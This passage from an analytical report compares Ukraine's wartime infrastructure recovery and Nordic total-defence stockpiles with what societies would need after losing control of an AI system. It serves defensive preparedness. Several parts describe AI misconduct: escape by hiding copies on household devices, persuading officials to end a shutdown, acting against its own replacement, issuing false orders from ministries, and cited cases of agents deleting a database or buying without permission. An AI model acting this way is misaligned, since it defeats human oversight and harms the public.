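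Stocks still matter because they give people time to find new suppliers and repair damage. Ukraine started the war with almost no oil reserves, so it had little of that time and faced a fuel crisis within weeks.

The lesson about a shared picture is the weakest of the six, at least in the agency's own example. Phone apps work very well while the phone network is up, but the IEA found that Russian attacks made digital channels unreliable. The state also lost data it needed. Martial law released companies from their duty to report statistics, and parliament restored reporting only in June 2025, so for more than three years nobody had detailed figures on industrial and household energy use. Secrecy about the grid, though understandable, made it harder for foreign partners to help.

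Finland has less to learn about cooperation with companies, because its industry pools already do this work. *Digitaalisen yhteiskunnan resilienssi on huoltovarmuuden selkäranka* (Hartikainen, 2026), slides by one of the agency's directors, cites Ukraine as showing the need for real-time readiness and for cooperation across industries and borders. Social care is a bigger gap. A study commissioned by the agency and described in Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *Selvitys* (2026) found that the need for care grows in wartime just as staff and money become scarcer. In Ukraine, voluntary organisations and local communities did much of the work of reaching people who needed help. Finland's care services have good laws and trained staff, but the agency warns that neither guarantees the services would keep working in a long crisis.

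The evidence behind the six lessons has limits. The agency relied on its own monitoring and on study trips, and hosts tend to show visitors what works. It also kept the public version general to avoid revealing Finland's weak points. Still, the Green Deal Ukraina report, based partly on interviews, lists similar lessons, including fast repair, spare equipment, dispersal and communication with the public.

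### Other people's money and satellites

Ukraine has had foreign help. In August 2026, forty countries were helping it collect equipment and money for repairs, and it had already received more than 3,300 tonnes of parts from closed power stations in Lithuania and Germany. The EU had sent nearly 10,000 generators by January, and at least three billion euros for energy security, according to Το Βήμα's *Ουκρανία* (2026). Foreign aid has also paid for much of the civilian budget, including pensions and teachers' salaries, while Ukraine's own taxes have gone largely to the army. Most of its air defence missiles come from abroad, and when they run short, attacks cause damage faster than crews can repair it.

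Ukraine's communications also depend on foreigners. An hour before the invasion, hackers disabled modems of Viasat, a satellite company that Ukraine's military used. Within days the American company SpaceX was supplying terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Soldiers, hospitals and repair crews came to rely on tens of thousands of them, many paid for by Poland and other allies. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In July 2025 a software fault stopped Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the front lost their connections. Starlink is very hard to destroy because it is spread over thousands of satellites and terminals, but a single foreign company or a bad update can shut it down.

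Ukraine copied its public records abroad for similar reasons. The law had required the state to keep its data in the country until parliament changed it in February 2022, a week before the invasion. Officials then began copying property, tax and education registers to the cloud services of Amazon and other foreign companies. Early in the invasion, a Russian missile hit a government data centre. Because of the copies, Ukrainians could still prove who owned a flat or had a degree, but the state now relied on foreign companies and working connections to reach its own files.

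Both decisions were probably right in a war against Russia, but they would be a poor model for a failure that began in the cloud or the satellite network.

### Running out of people

Ukraine's greatest shortage is of staff, which Finland's agency puts first on its list. Interviewees for the Green Deal Ukraina report estimated that critical infrastructure was short of 25–30% of its personnel. By November 2025 the war had killed about 160 energy workers. In early 2026 more than 200 emergency crews were working in Kyiv, and the energy ministry promised more crews so that exhausted workers could rest, according to haqqin.az's *Россия продолжает бить по Украине*.

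The army needs the same people. In 2022 it had more volunteers than it could arm, but volunteers became scarcer as the war went on. In 2024 the government lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 and tightened the rules for everyone else. Videos of recruiters forcing men into minibuses have caused anger ever since. Companies that the state considers critical can exempt a share of their employees from the draft, which leads to arguments about which companies qualify and suspicions that some men have bought their exemptions. Ukraine has had to decide whom to exempt while short of both soldiers and electricians. Finland settles some of this in peacetime by letting employers request exemptions in advance for the people they can't spare.

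The early numbers can therefore mislead. A hundred thousand people signed up in ten days, in an emergency with a clear cause, but that is little evidence of whether they, or anyone else, will still be willing in the fifth year. Exhaustion also affects politics. As winter approached in 2026, Zelensky openly criticised Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, for preparing too slowly, while Klitschko insisted that schools and clinics would have generators. The Green Deal Ukraina report also found that it was not clear enough who was responsible for managing a crisis and dividing scarce resources.

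### Where the comparison stops

Ukraine has faced a human enemy, with limits that an AI system outside human control might not have. Russia has a limited number of missiles, chooses targets for political as well as military reasons, and responds to threats and bargaining. It has avoided striking Ukraine's working reactors directly, presumably because it fears the reaction abroad, and those reactors now produce more than half of the country's electricity. Strikes on energy also paused in the spring of 2025. Ukrainians know who is attacking them, which makes it easier to ask them for sacrifices. After a loss of control of AI, people might not even agree that anything was attacking them.

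Ukraine's western borders have stayed open. Millions of people could leave, many of them children and old people who would otherwise have needed heating and care in Ukraine. Generators, transformers and up to 2.5 GW of electricity could come in. If Poland, Germany and Lithuania had suffered the same failure at the same time, they would have kept their generators for their own use.

Most importantly, the government stayed in command. Zelensky remained in Kyiv, the banks opened, ministries paid salaries, and repair crews knew whose permission they needed before working on a damaged line. Volunteers and mayors did a great deal on their own initiative, but always alongside a state that could pass a law in a day and fund what it required. The war therefore doesn't show how long they could have kept the country running without a functioning government.

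## What would people need in order to recover from losing control of an AI system?

People recovering from a loss of control over AI might have neither the visible enemy nor the working government that Ukraine has. Their needs would depend on what had gone wrong, and most of the work classifying the possibilities dates from 2025 or later.

### Sorting the cases

Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Governments need a plan to stop the system and recover in the costly cases, but they can do nothing once an impossible one has begun, so he wants them to find the impossible cases in advance and turn them into costly ones. One of his examples is a power grid that people can always shut down by hand, whatever has happened to its software, and that won't restart until two people authorise it in person.

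He counts recovery as impossible if people go extinct, or if they survive but permanently lose any say in events. In a crisis, though, nobody could be sure whether recovery was possible. A government that wrongly concluded it was impossible might stop trying, so it would do better to follow its recovery plan either way.

Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss, an AI system deliberately works against human control. In an accidental loss, people lose control without any system resisting them, for instance because many AI systems react to one another too fast for people to step in, or because a country depends on AI so heavily that it can't agree to switch it off.

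For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which cut connections automatically and let people investigate afterwards. Stock exchanges use the same principle when they halt trading in a crash, as do nuclear reactors when they shut down because a reading has left the safe range. Against an adversary he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise one step at a time and keep each step in force until they verify that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure people have to switch off.

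| Class | Accidental loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system |
| 1: networks and computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up the national network | Cutting networks and computing power, together with other countries |
| 2: power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across borders | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, at catastrophic cost |

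Responders would have to know early whether they face an accident or an adversary, and this is the weak point. Engineers design a circuit-breaker to reset quickly, which is appropriate after an accident but dangerous with an adversary. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling them apart is very important, but leaves how to do it to later work.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort cases by harm. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. From these they derived three degrees:

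- Deviation is harm that people can contain fairly easily and that costs less than about 1.4 billion dollars. The figure is an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government set in 2011 for a cyberattack on data to count as a national event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, but not impossible. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

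Recovery mainly concerns bounded loss of control, because ordinary repairs are enough after a deviation and nobody is left to make repairs after an extinction. The eight scenarios between these extremes show what writers have imagined in detail, but they are weak evidence of what is likely.

The method also uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, which Stix and colleagues meant to measure separately. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a failure that does enormous damage in an hour from a milder one that nobody can stop for a year. This matters for recovery because people would need ambulances and repair crews after the first, but another way of doing the work during the second. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for future research.

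Small losses of control already occur. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stix and colleagues describe two earlier cases. A coding system deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing, and a shopping agent bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest price. These cases don't show how a country would recover from a large loss of control, because the people involved still had working phones, banks and managers.

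In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life as companies and governments build AI into more of what they do. If he is right, recovery would be more like the repeated repairs in Ukraine than like rebuilding after a single earthquake.

The rival definitions make it harder to decide when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). In the crisis exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, officials wanted governments to agree on such thresholds beforehand. China at least has a category for AI security incidents, which it classes alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency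 Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Is a serious loss only a matter of time?

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an advanced AI system already has, or could get, the abilities and access it would need to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. They compare it to a bomb that someone has wired but not yet set off. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or a malfunction.

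Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that control would eventually fail unless people kept holding the danger off. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could rule out every malfunction in advance. According to the paper, no complex technology has yet avoided all such failures.

Much of this argument depends on the word "eventually". If the chance of a trigger stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if engineers halve that 1% risk every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Stix and colleagues reply, in effect, that each new system and each new use brings another chance of a trigger, so the risk may not fall steadily. That is a good reason to prepare for recovery, but it doesn't make a serious loss of control inevitable.

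### From the off switch to the ballot box

People would have to stop the system, make sure it stays stopped, keep everyone alive in the meantime, and restore services and accountable government. The order is approximate, because people need water from the first day.

To stop the system, people might have to shut down infrastructure, which Gruetzemacher ranks roughly by how much harm its loss would do to everyone else, from data centres to the power supply. A country that closes only its data centres still has light and heat, but one without power soon has trouble with almost everything. If nobody can tell which equipment the system is using, officials may have to switch off a great deal of unrelated equipment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people must be able to see what is happening and trace it to a source, and must have the authority to interrupt it.

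**Keeping it stopped.** After an accident, operators could restart equipment in a limited "safe mode" and check it before resuming normal operation. With an adversary, officials may not be able to be certain that the equipment is safe. Gruetzemacher's most cautious options are to replace some of the equipment or leave it off indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not networks. He doubts that governments would do this unless the damage had been close to existential. How much food and medicine the country needs depends on how long this stage lasts, which nobody can know in advance.

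People would need food, medicines and energy to stay alive. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he complains that no state has acted on their findings. Finland and Switzerland store food, but for other reasons and in amounts meant for other emergencies. Medicines and energy are harder, and he notes that countries that heat with gas could be especially vulnerable in midwinter.

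**Restoring services.** He would concentrate on restoring government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. The restored services must not depend on whatever failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that spare capacity can help or harm. A second data centre can keep patient records available during a shutdown, but if it runs the same faulty AI system, people have another site to shut down.

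**Restoring accountable government.** A cabinet that has ruled by emergency decree for months must hand its powers back. This is the easiest stage to leave unfinished, because people notice when the electricity returns but are less likely to notice that parliament hasn't met since the shutdown. A law that ends emergency powers on a fixed date, unless parliament meets and renews them, would at least force someone to raise the issue.

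*Reframing AI Loss of Control* focuses on what people must still be able to do in order to recover. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. People have never had complete control, so they need to be able to absorb a failure, reset and rebuild. They need working systems for this at every level, because a loss at one level can spread upwards. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even once the ship could not be saved, most passengers would probably have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

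The paper lists four conditions for control. In a town whose waterworks has no working control software, for example, the council must first be able to meet, decide that water takes priority over street lighting, and change that decision if a main bursts. Second, operators must be able to find out how full the reservoir is, choose what to do and open a valve by hand. Third, there must be enough operators to cover nights and several faults at once. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so it had to leave a hijacked airliner bound for Geneva to French and Italian jets. Finally, the people involved must not work against one another, as the hospital and the waterworks would if both were counting on the same tanker of diesel.

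Recovery needs working institutions at more than one level, because a surviving national government can't open a local valve, and a town can't make its own insulin.

### How sure must officials be before they switch off?

Shutdown resilience is a society's ability to bear the harm of switching off networks, computing or power to stop an AI system. It affects the decision to shut down as well as what happens afterwards. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how.

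Suppose officials suspect that an AI system in the power grid is out of control. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss a shutdown would avert if it is, and *C* the harm the shutdown itself would do. The country suffers *C* whether or not the danger is real. On average, then, a shutdown pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

A shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above *C* / *L*. If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, this threshold is 20%. If stored food, backup generators and practised crews cut *C* to 10, it falls to 10%. Suppose officials put the danger at 15%. A shutdown would then avert an average loss of 15, which is more than its cost of 10 in the prepared country but less than its cost of 20 in the unprepared one, so officials should order it only in the prepared country.

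A shutdown might also fail. If *s* is the chance that it works, the condition becomes *p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, and the threshold rises to *C* / (*s* × *L*).

| Harm of the shutdown (*C*), with *L* = 100 | Threshold if it always works | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |

An unreliable switch can therefore cancel everything a country gains by preparing. If *C* is 20 and the switch works less than 20% of the time, a shutdown wouldn't be worthwhile even if the danger were certain, and officials would need another way to stop the system.

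Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If a day's investigation raises *p* from 10% to 30% while the chance of a successful shutdown drops from 90% to 30%, the product of the two stays at 9%, so the case for acting is no stronger than before.

If officials act whenever they put the danger at 15%, and their estimates are accurate, 17 out of 20 shutdowns will be false alarms. Each shutdown could be the right decision on the evidence available, but the formula doesn't account for how one shutdown affects the next. After the third false alarm, some companies would probably ignore the order, and *s* would fall. Better detection would reduce false alarms, so it deserves as much attention as larger stocks.

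Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler rule, that each class of containment becomes justified when an incident does roughly as much damage as the containment would. In the formula, that means acting once *L* reaches *C*, which is correct only if the danger is certain and the shutdown is sure to work. If the chance of real danger is 20%, *L* has to be five times *C*. He does demand extremely high confidence before the most drastic shutdowns, but concedes that officials may not reach it quickly.

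The calculation works best for bounded losses. If the possible loss is human extinction, *L* is so large that the threshold is almost zero. With *L* at 100,000 and *C* at 20, the threshold would be 0.02%, and no official can distinguish a risk of 0.02% from one a tenth as large. A single figure for *C* also doesn't show who suffers. A power cut that is merely unpleasant for most people could kill someone on a home ventilator within hours, so giving such people backup power first may be among the cheapest ways to lower *C*.

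### Losing control without an incident

Some losses of control would be so gradual that officials would have no sensible moment to use the switch. Stix and colleagues call this a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when people lost control. Gruetzemacher's slow capture is the same danger. A reserve can also decay unnoticed, as the out-of-date forms in Sweden's archives show.

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system drafts the decisions. At first, experienced staff check every draft. The drafts are usually right, so the checks get shorter. The experienced staff retire, and their successors have never assessed a claim from the beginning. Ten years later, an official still signs each decision, but nobody in the office could have made it, even though the AI system has never disobeyed anyone.

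*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes two cases in which parts of this happened in companies. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly suggested the phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

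The payments company Klarna lost capacity rather than authority. It said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolved routine questions in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for a person. Klarna sharply reduced hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could recover because many people know how to answer customers' questions. A tax authority that had lost its assessors would find few on the job market, and fewer still if other authorities were hiring at the same time. Many might be, because they could depend on the same few AI suppliers. Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025.

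People have always given up skills when they got better tools, and a town doesn't need a blacksmith in case its lorries fail. Losing skills to AI is a reasonable worry only when people can't live or govern themselves without the work and the AI could fail everywhere at once. Water supply, payments and benefits assessment fit that description much better than writing advertising slogans does.

Gradual dependence also changes the shutdown calculation. If it raises *C* from 10 to 60, with *L* still at 100, officials need to be 60% sure of the danger before they act. They may also be worse at estimating the danger, because the staff who would have noticed strange decisions have left. Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their scenarios because its cost is too uncertain to estimate. A measure in dollars might miss it anyway, because an office that is losing its skills can look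 cheaper to run every year.

People would need to know how to do the work the AI system had been doing, and stored goods are little help with that. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends that organisations give AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, and keep a plan for doing the work if they have to withdraw the system. Organisations need to practise the plan regularly, or it will soon become a formality.

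### Would preparation deter a hostile AI?

Gruetzemacher claims that resilience could also deter an AI system from trying to take control. The threat of a shutdown is more credible if the country can survive one, so a system considering a takeover would face a greater risk of failure. Secure infrastructure would also make a takeover harder to plan. He limits the claim to adversarial cases, since deterrence can't prevent a malfunction.

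The argument resembles nuclear deterrence, from which he also borrows the escalation ladder. But it depends on a hostile AI weighing losses as the planners expect. Nuclear planners could assume that enemy leaders wanted to stay alive and keep their cities. Nobody knows what a hostile AI would count as a loss, or whether it would estimate its chances sensibly.

Gruetzemacher himself raises the most awkward case, a system that expects its developers to replace it soon. If the system has goals it couldn't pursue after being replaced, it gains nothing by waiting. It might then act on even a 5% chance of success, and better preparation that cut the chance to 2% wouldn't change its choice.

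A very capable system might also wait. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that an AI smarter than humans would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it was too late for anyone to respond. Waiting could count as a partial success for deterrence because it gives people time, but they would have to use that time well. If they became more dependent on AI, *C* would rise, and the threat of a shutdown would become less credible each year.

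Stored food and practised crews reduce the harm of a shutdown whether or not the AI system takes them into account, and that is enough reason for a government to pay for them. It shouldn't pay for them as a deterrent, because no experiment or past case shows that resilience deters AI systems.

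## Against which kinds of loss of control would these models help?

How much total defence would help depends on what people have lost control of and for how long.

The table rates seven parts of total defence against five cases. Every rating is an inference from how these parts worked in wars, storms and shortages, because no country has used any of them against a loss of control over AI.

| Measure | Networks off for days | Power also off for months | Fast accidental cascade | Slow dependence over years | Hostile system inside the state |
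|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Some help | Much | Some | Little | Some |
| Shelters | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Reservists | Some | Some | Little | Little | Could backfire |
| Local authorities | Much | Much | Some | Some | Some |
| Prepared companies | Much | Much | Much | Some | Little |
| Voluntary organisations | Some | Much | Little | Little | Some |
| Exercises | Much | Some | Much | Much | Some |

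Shelters are the least useful part of these models here, although in Switzerland and Sweden they outlasted most of the other parts. They protect people from blast and gas, which a failed computer system doesn't produce. In a long power cut, a school hall is easier to heat and light than a concrete cellar. Shelters would be more useful against a hostile system that controls missiles or drones, which could put people in much the same danger as a war.

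### A few days without networks

Suppose a government switches off data networks and data centres for five days to stop an AI system, but leaves the power on. Homes would be warm and warehouses full, but nobody could look up what was in the warehouses, who had ordered it or whether it had passed its checks. *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* (Alzuhair, 2026) describes this weakness in the British food system, where moving food depends on database records and automated approval.

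Gruetzemacher thinks even a few days without digital infrastructure could severely disrupt supply chains or make them collapse completely. He adds that nothing like this has happened before, so any estimate of the disruption is a guess.

Prepared companies would probably help most here. A wholesaler that has agreed on standing deliveries with its shops can send them the same goods as the week before and sort out the invoices later. Exercises matter nearly as much, because five days is too short to invent a paper system and teach it to the staff. A local council can settle disputes on the spot, for example by promising to pay a petrol station whose card reader isn't working.

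The other measures would help less. Three days' food at home would keep people out of the shops while managers got organised, but the networks would be back before the state had milled much of its stored grain. If someone could contact reservists and volunteers without texting them, they could carry messages and check on people who live alone.

### Two weeks or a year without power

In the second, much harder case, the government also cuts the power on 10 January, in a country with Finland's population and stocks. The table compares a restoration that takes two weeks with one that takes a year, counting 30 days to a month.

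| Supply | Runs out | If power returns after two weeks | If power returns after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household supplies, 72 hours | 13 January | 11 days short | 362 days short |
| Fuel, five months | About 9 June | Enough | About 215 days short |
| Grain, six months | About 9 July | Enough | About 185 days short |
| Grain, nine months | About 7 October | Enough | About 95 days short |

Telephones and the internet would fail before any of these supplies. According to *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the government's internal networks would last a few days on backup power, and radio would last longest. Water would be the next problem in any town whose pumps had no generator.

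In the two-week case, the country has plenty of food, but it is in the wrong place. To live on grain alone, 5.6 million people would need about 3,500 tonnes of flour a day, or around 115 lorry loads of 30 tonnes each. In practice, shops and warehouses would have other food, but moving it would also take lorries. So deliveries are the first thing to run short, on the fourth day.

Grain in a silo is almost useless without mills, fuel and transport. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand after a nuclear war, points out that people can cook and eat grain unmilled. But they have to get it home first, and boiling it takes clean water and a lot of heat, which an electric cooker can't supply in a power cut. Much of Finland's extra grain was oats, which usually have a tough husk that a mill has to remove.

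Households in cold countries would need another source of heat. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*, from the research organisation Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, includes a paper showing how to turn a household oven into a wood-burning stove. This could be useful in a heavily forested country if people learned the method before the winter they needed it.

In the year-long case, the fuel runs out before the grain. The last month of a six-month grain reserve would stay in its silos because there would be no diesel to move it, as would the last four months of a nine-month reserve. Buying more grain without more fuel would help only people who lived close enough to a silo to collect it by hand.

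Finnish farmers sow in May and harvest mostly in August and September, so the fuel would last through sowing but run out before the harvest. Planners could set diesel aside for the combine harvesters, but they would have to do so in the first weeks, when hospitals and waterworks would also be asking for it.

These dates assume that people use fuel at the rate the planners expected. If rationing halved consumption, the fuel would last until early November, and if generators doubled consumption, it would run out by late March. The five-month supply also includes fuel for power and heating plants, some of which lorries could not burn. Medicines might run out before fuel or grain. A three-month supply, roughly the Swiss target for many medicines, would last until about 10 April.

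Whether restoration would take a year depends partly on whether equipment has to be replaced. After a deliberate shutdown, the power stations and cables might be undamaged, and officials would keep them off only because they couldn't be sure the AI system was gone. They might then restore power to a few places at a time, which would make a year-long restoration much less deadly. But if they decided to replace suspect equipment, or the system had damaged it, they could wait a year or more for large transformers. A committee of the US National Academies warns that fully restoring a failed grid may take a long time, and that the effects could go on spreading through society even afterwards.

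Ukraine's experience suggests that local councils, companies with their own repair crews, and voluntary organisations would all help a great deal over a period of months. Reservists are a useful source of labour, as long as the army doesn't call up people needed for repairs, such as electricians. Exercises get a lower rating than in the five-day case because a three-day exercise teaches people little about how to cope in the third month.

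### Feeding people when industry stops

Researchers have modelled what people would eat after a widespread loss of electricity, mostly with solar storms, cyberattacks and high-altitude nuclear explosions in mind. Such an explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics across a continent.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of the United States in which food depends on the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and workers. If a cyberattack badly damaged the grid and repairs took weeks or a few months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if food was shared fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse knocked out most of the continental grid and recovery took a year, there could be famine.

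Blouin and colleagues checked the model against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019. That test is sensible but short. *Venezuela's Man-Made Power Outage*, published by the American think tank CSIS, reported that most cities had no electricity for more than 90 hours. A model that is accurate for four days may still be wrong about the tenth month, when people have moved away, fallen ill or stopped going to work.

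Fair sharing is also a large assumption. Somebody has to count the food, ration it and stop the people nearest the warehouse from taking everything. A country at war usually has a government to do this, but a country that has lost control of AI might not.

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how much farmers could still grow of the four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat worldwide. They fitted a statistical model to present-day yields around the world, using data on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, then calculated what the same land would produce without most of what industry supplies.

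In the first year, farmers have diesel for their machines, but little more than a tenth of the usual fertiliser and no electric irrigation pumps. From the second year they have no diesel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and have to rely on draft animals and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
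| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

In Europe, yields of the four crops would fall by about 25% in the first year and 44% after that. Europeans could offset some of this loss by eating grain that now goes to animals.

The true losses could easily be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues left out modern seed varieties because they had no good data on them, and they say this probably makes their estimates too low. Their model was also poor at predicting low yields, which were what they wanted to know about. They assume that some transport still runs and, as *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* acknowledges, that people can make and distribute enough hand tools and animal-drawn equipment. A Finnish dairy farmer with a milking robot probably doesn't own a yoke, and his cows aren't trained to pull equipment.

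*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, an older paper by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, assumes lower yields but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It assumes that yields would fall by about 60%, to pre-industrial levels, and estimates that the world could still produce 2,400 kilocalories per person a day if people ate almost no meat and wasted far less. Europe would produce only 1,300, roughly half of what an adult needs, although it would start with about seven months of stored food.

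Cole and colleagues consider closing Europe's food gap by moving 280 million people to other continents, on sailing ships if necessary. They think other sources of food, such as fishing and farm residues, would probably make this unnecessary. They say they are assessing only what is technically possible, leaving out economics and politics. Those include most of what a government would have to worry about, such as whether North American countries would admit the migrants.

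Working factories make a large difference. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) looks at the reverse case, in which the United States loses its farming but keeps its infrastructure, and can live on its food reserves while industry scales up other foods. *Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) likewise stresses rapid scaling and international trade. Many of these foods, such as protein that bacteria make from natural gas, need industry, so they would be little help after a shutdown that included the power. According to *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, storing years' worth of food would be too expensive, take many years and make present malnutrition worse.

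David Denkenberger, a researcher at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, co-wrote most of these papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their absolute numbers may be unreliable. The broad result, that a shutdown of a few weeks is survivable with rationing and a year-long one may not be, is more believable, and it agrees with the simple dates worked out from Finland's stocks. It also suggests that shortening a shutdown by a month could help more than adding a month's grain to the stocks.

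### Too fast or too slow for a stockpile

An accidental cascade spreads from one service to the next faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher compares it to a flash crash, in which automated trading makes share prices fall sharply within minutes. ITU's *When digital systems fail*, written with the UN's disaster-risk office and the French university Sciences Po, warns of a "digital pandemic" that could begin with an event as ordinary as a solar storm or a cut cable.

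Automatic circuit-breakers have to stop a cascade, because nobody could call up a reservist or open a grain store in time. But Gruetzemacher wants a breaker that leaves the service disconnected if it fails, and somebody then has to inspect it. A company that keeps its own engineers and has practised restarting by hand could cut an interruption from a week to an afternoon, which is why companies and exercises are rated highly. Stocks and local authorities would make the wait easier, while reservists and volunteers would hardly have arrived before it was over. If the repair failed and the outage lasted for months, the ratings for a long power cut would apply instead.

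If people come to depend on AI slowly, they have plenty of time to act, but no single event shows them when to do it. Food stockpiles, military reserves and shelters don't help a benefits office whose staff can no longer assess claims. Volunteers can't take over a tax system either, though they can help people through a bad month.

Exercises could help if the organisers switched the AI off. An office that worked without it for one week a year would find out which decisions its staff could no longer make, while there were still retired colleagues to ask. Local authorities and companies could also keep the skills in use, for example by deciding every twentieth case without AI. The models get only a middling rating because nothing in the four national systems requires any of this. Finland's food exercise and its winter storms train people to cope with sudden interruptions, but an office can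 gradually lose a skill without any interruption to its work.

### When the orders come from the system

Total defence depends on people responding quickly to the state. Reservists report when called up, a fuel company draws down its reserves when the government allows it, and families believe the emergency broadcast. A hostile AI system that controlled the ministries' accounts and communications could exploit this. It could send the country's electricians to guard an unused airfield in Lapland, or tell the supply agency to sell its grain reserves.

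In Finland, the authority in charge in normal times also leads in a crisis. That rule is sensible in a flood, but here it would leave the compromised ministry in charge. Companies would also struggle, because they have spent years learning to plan with the state and trust its instructions. They therefore get a low rating, though some would surely notice that an order made no sense.

In this case, supplies and groups help if they don't depend on permission from higher authorities. Examples are food kept at home, a Red Cross group whose members know one another, and a council that can meet in person and pay for its own diesel. State grain does depend on such permission, so stocks as a whole get only a middling rating.

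The TIETO26 exercise exposed companies to false information, and future exercises could easily include a false order from a genuine government account. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players, acting as a committee of the US National Security Council, had to recommend a response to the president. That is useful practice for the people at the top of a working chain of command, but in this case people would already have lost that chain.

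Nobody knows whether reservists could defeat AI-controlled forces, and the losses of Ukraine's lightly armed battalions to heavy artillery give little reason to rely on it.

### An AI that could defeat every institution

The most serious objection is that an AI able to overcome armies, intelligence services and the companies that built it would also defeat all of these measures, including voluntary rescue services and grain stockpiles.

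An AI system that had escaped control could read a country's preparedness plans. Finland publishes its target for grain reserves, and a system already inside the ministries could read the unpublished plans too. It would then know roughly how long it had to wait out a shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes how it might do this. Before the shutdown, the system hides copies of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the news shows that people are reconnecting their networks, the program restarts the system. People would have eaten some of the reserves by then, so a second shutdown would begin with less food in reserve than the first.

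The AI system might also persuade people to end the shutdown. By March, after two months of cold, many would badly want to believe that the danger had passed. If the system could still reach a few of them, it would only need to convince somebody able to end the shutdown.

If an AI is that capable, the objection is right. Stockpiling grain would not defeat it, and a government that presented total defence as protection against superintelligence would be misleading people.

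The objection that an AI could read the plans and exploit them applies only to a hostile system, not to a cascading failure or an office whose staff have forgotten how to do their work. A government might also order a shutdown because of a system that was dangerous but not especially clever. Total defence is meant for cases like these, in which people still have the means to recover.

Even a hostile system might not be overwhelmingly capable at first. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post about an imagined model, suggests that a misaligned AI could be afraid to design a smarter successor. It would have to ensure that the successor shared its goals, the problem humans failed to solve when they built it. It might therefore escape and try to survive with roughly human-level abilities. This is a thought experiment, and a less cautious company could build a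 smarter system anyway.

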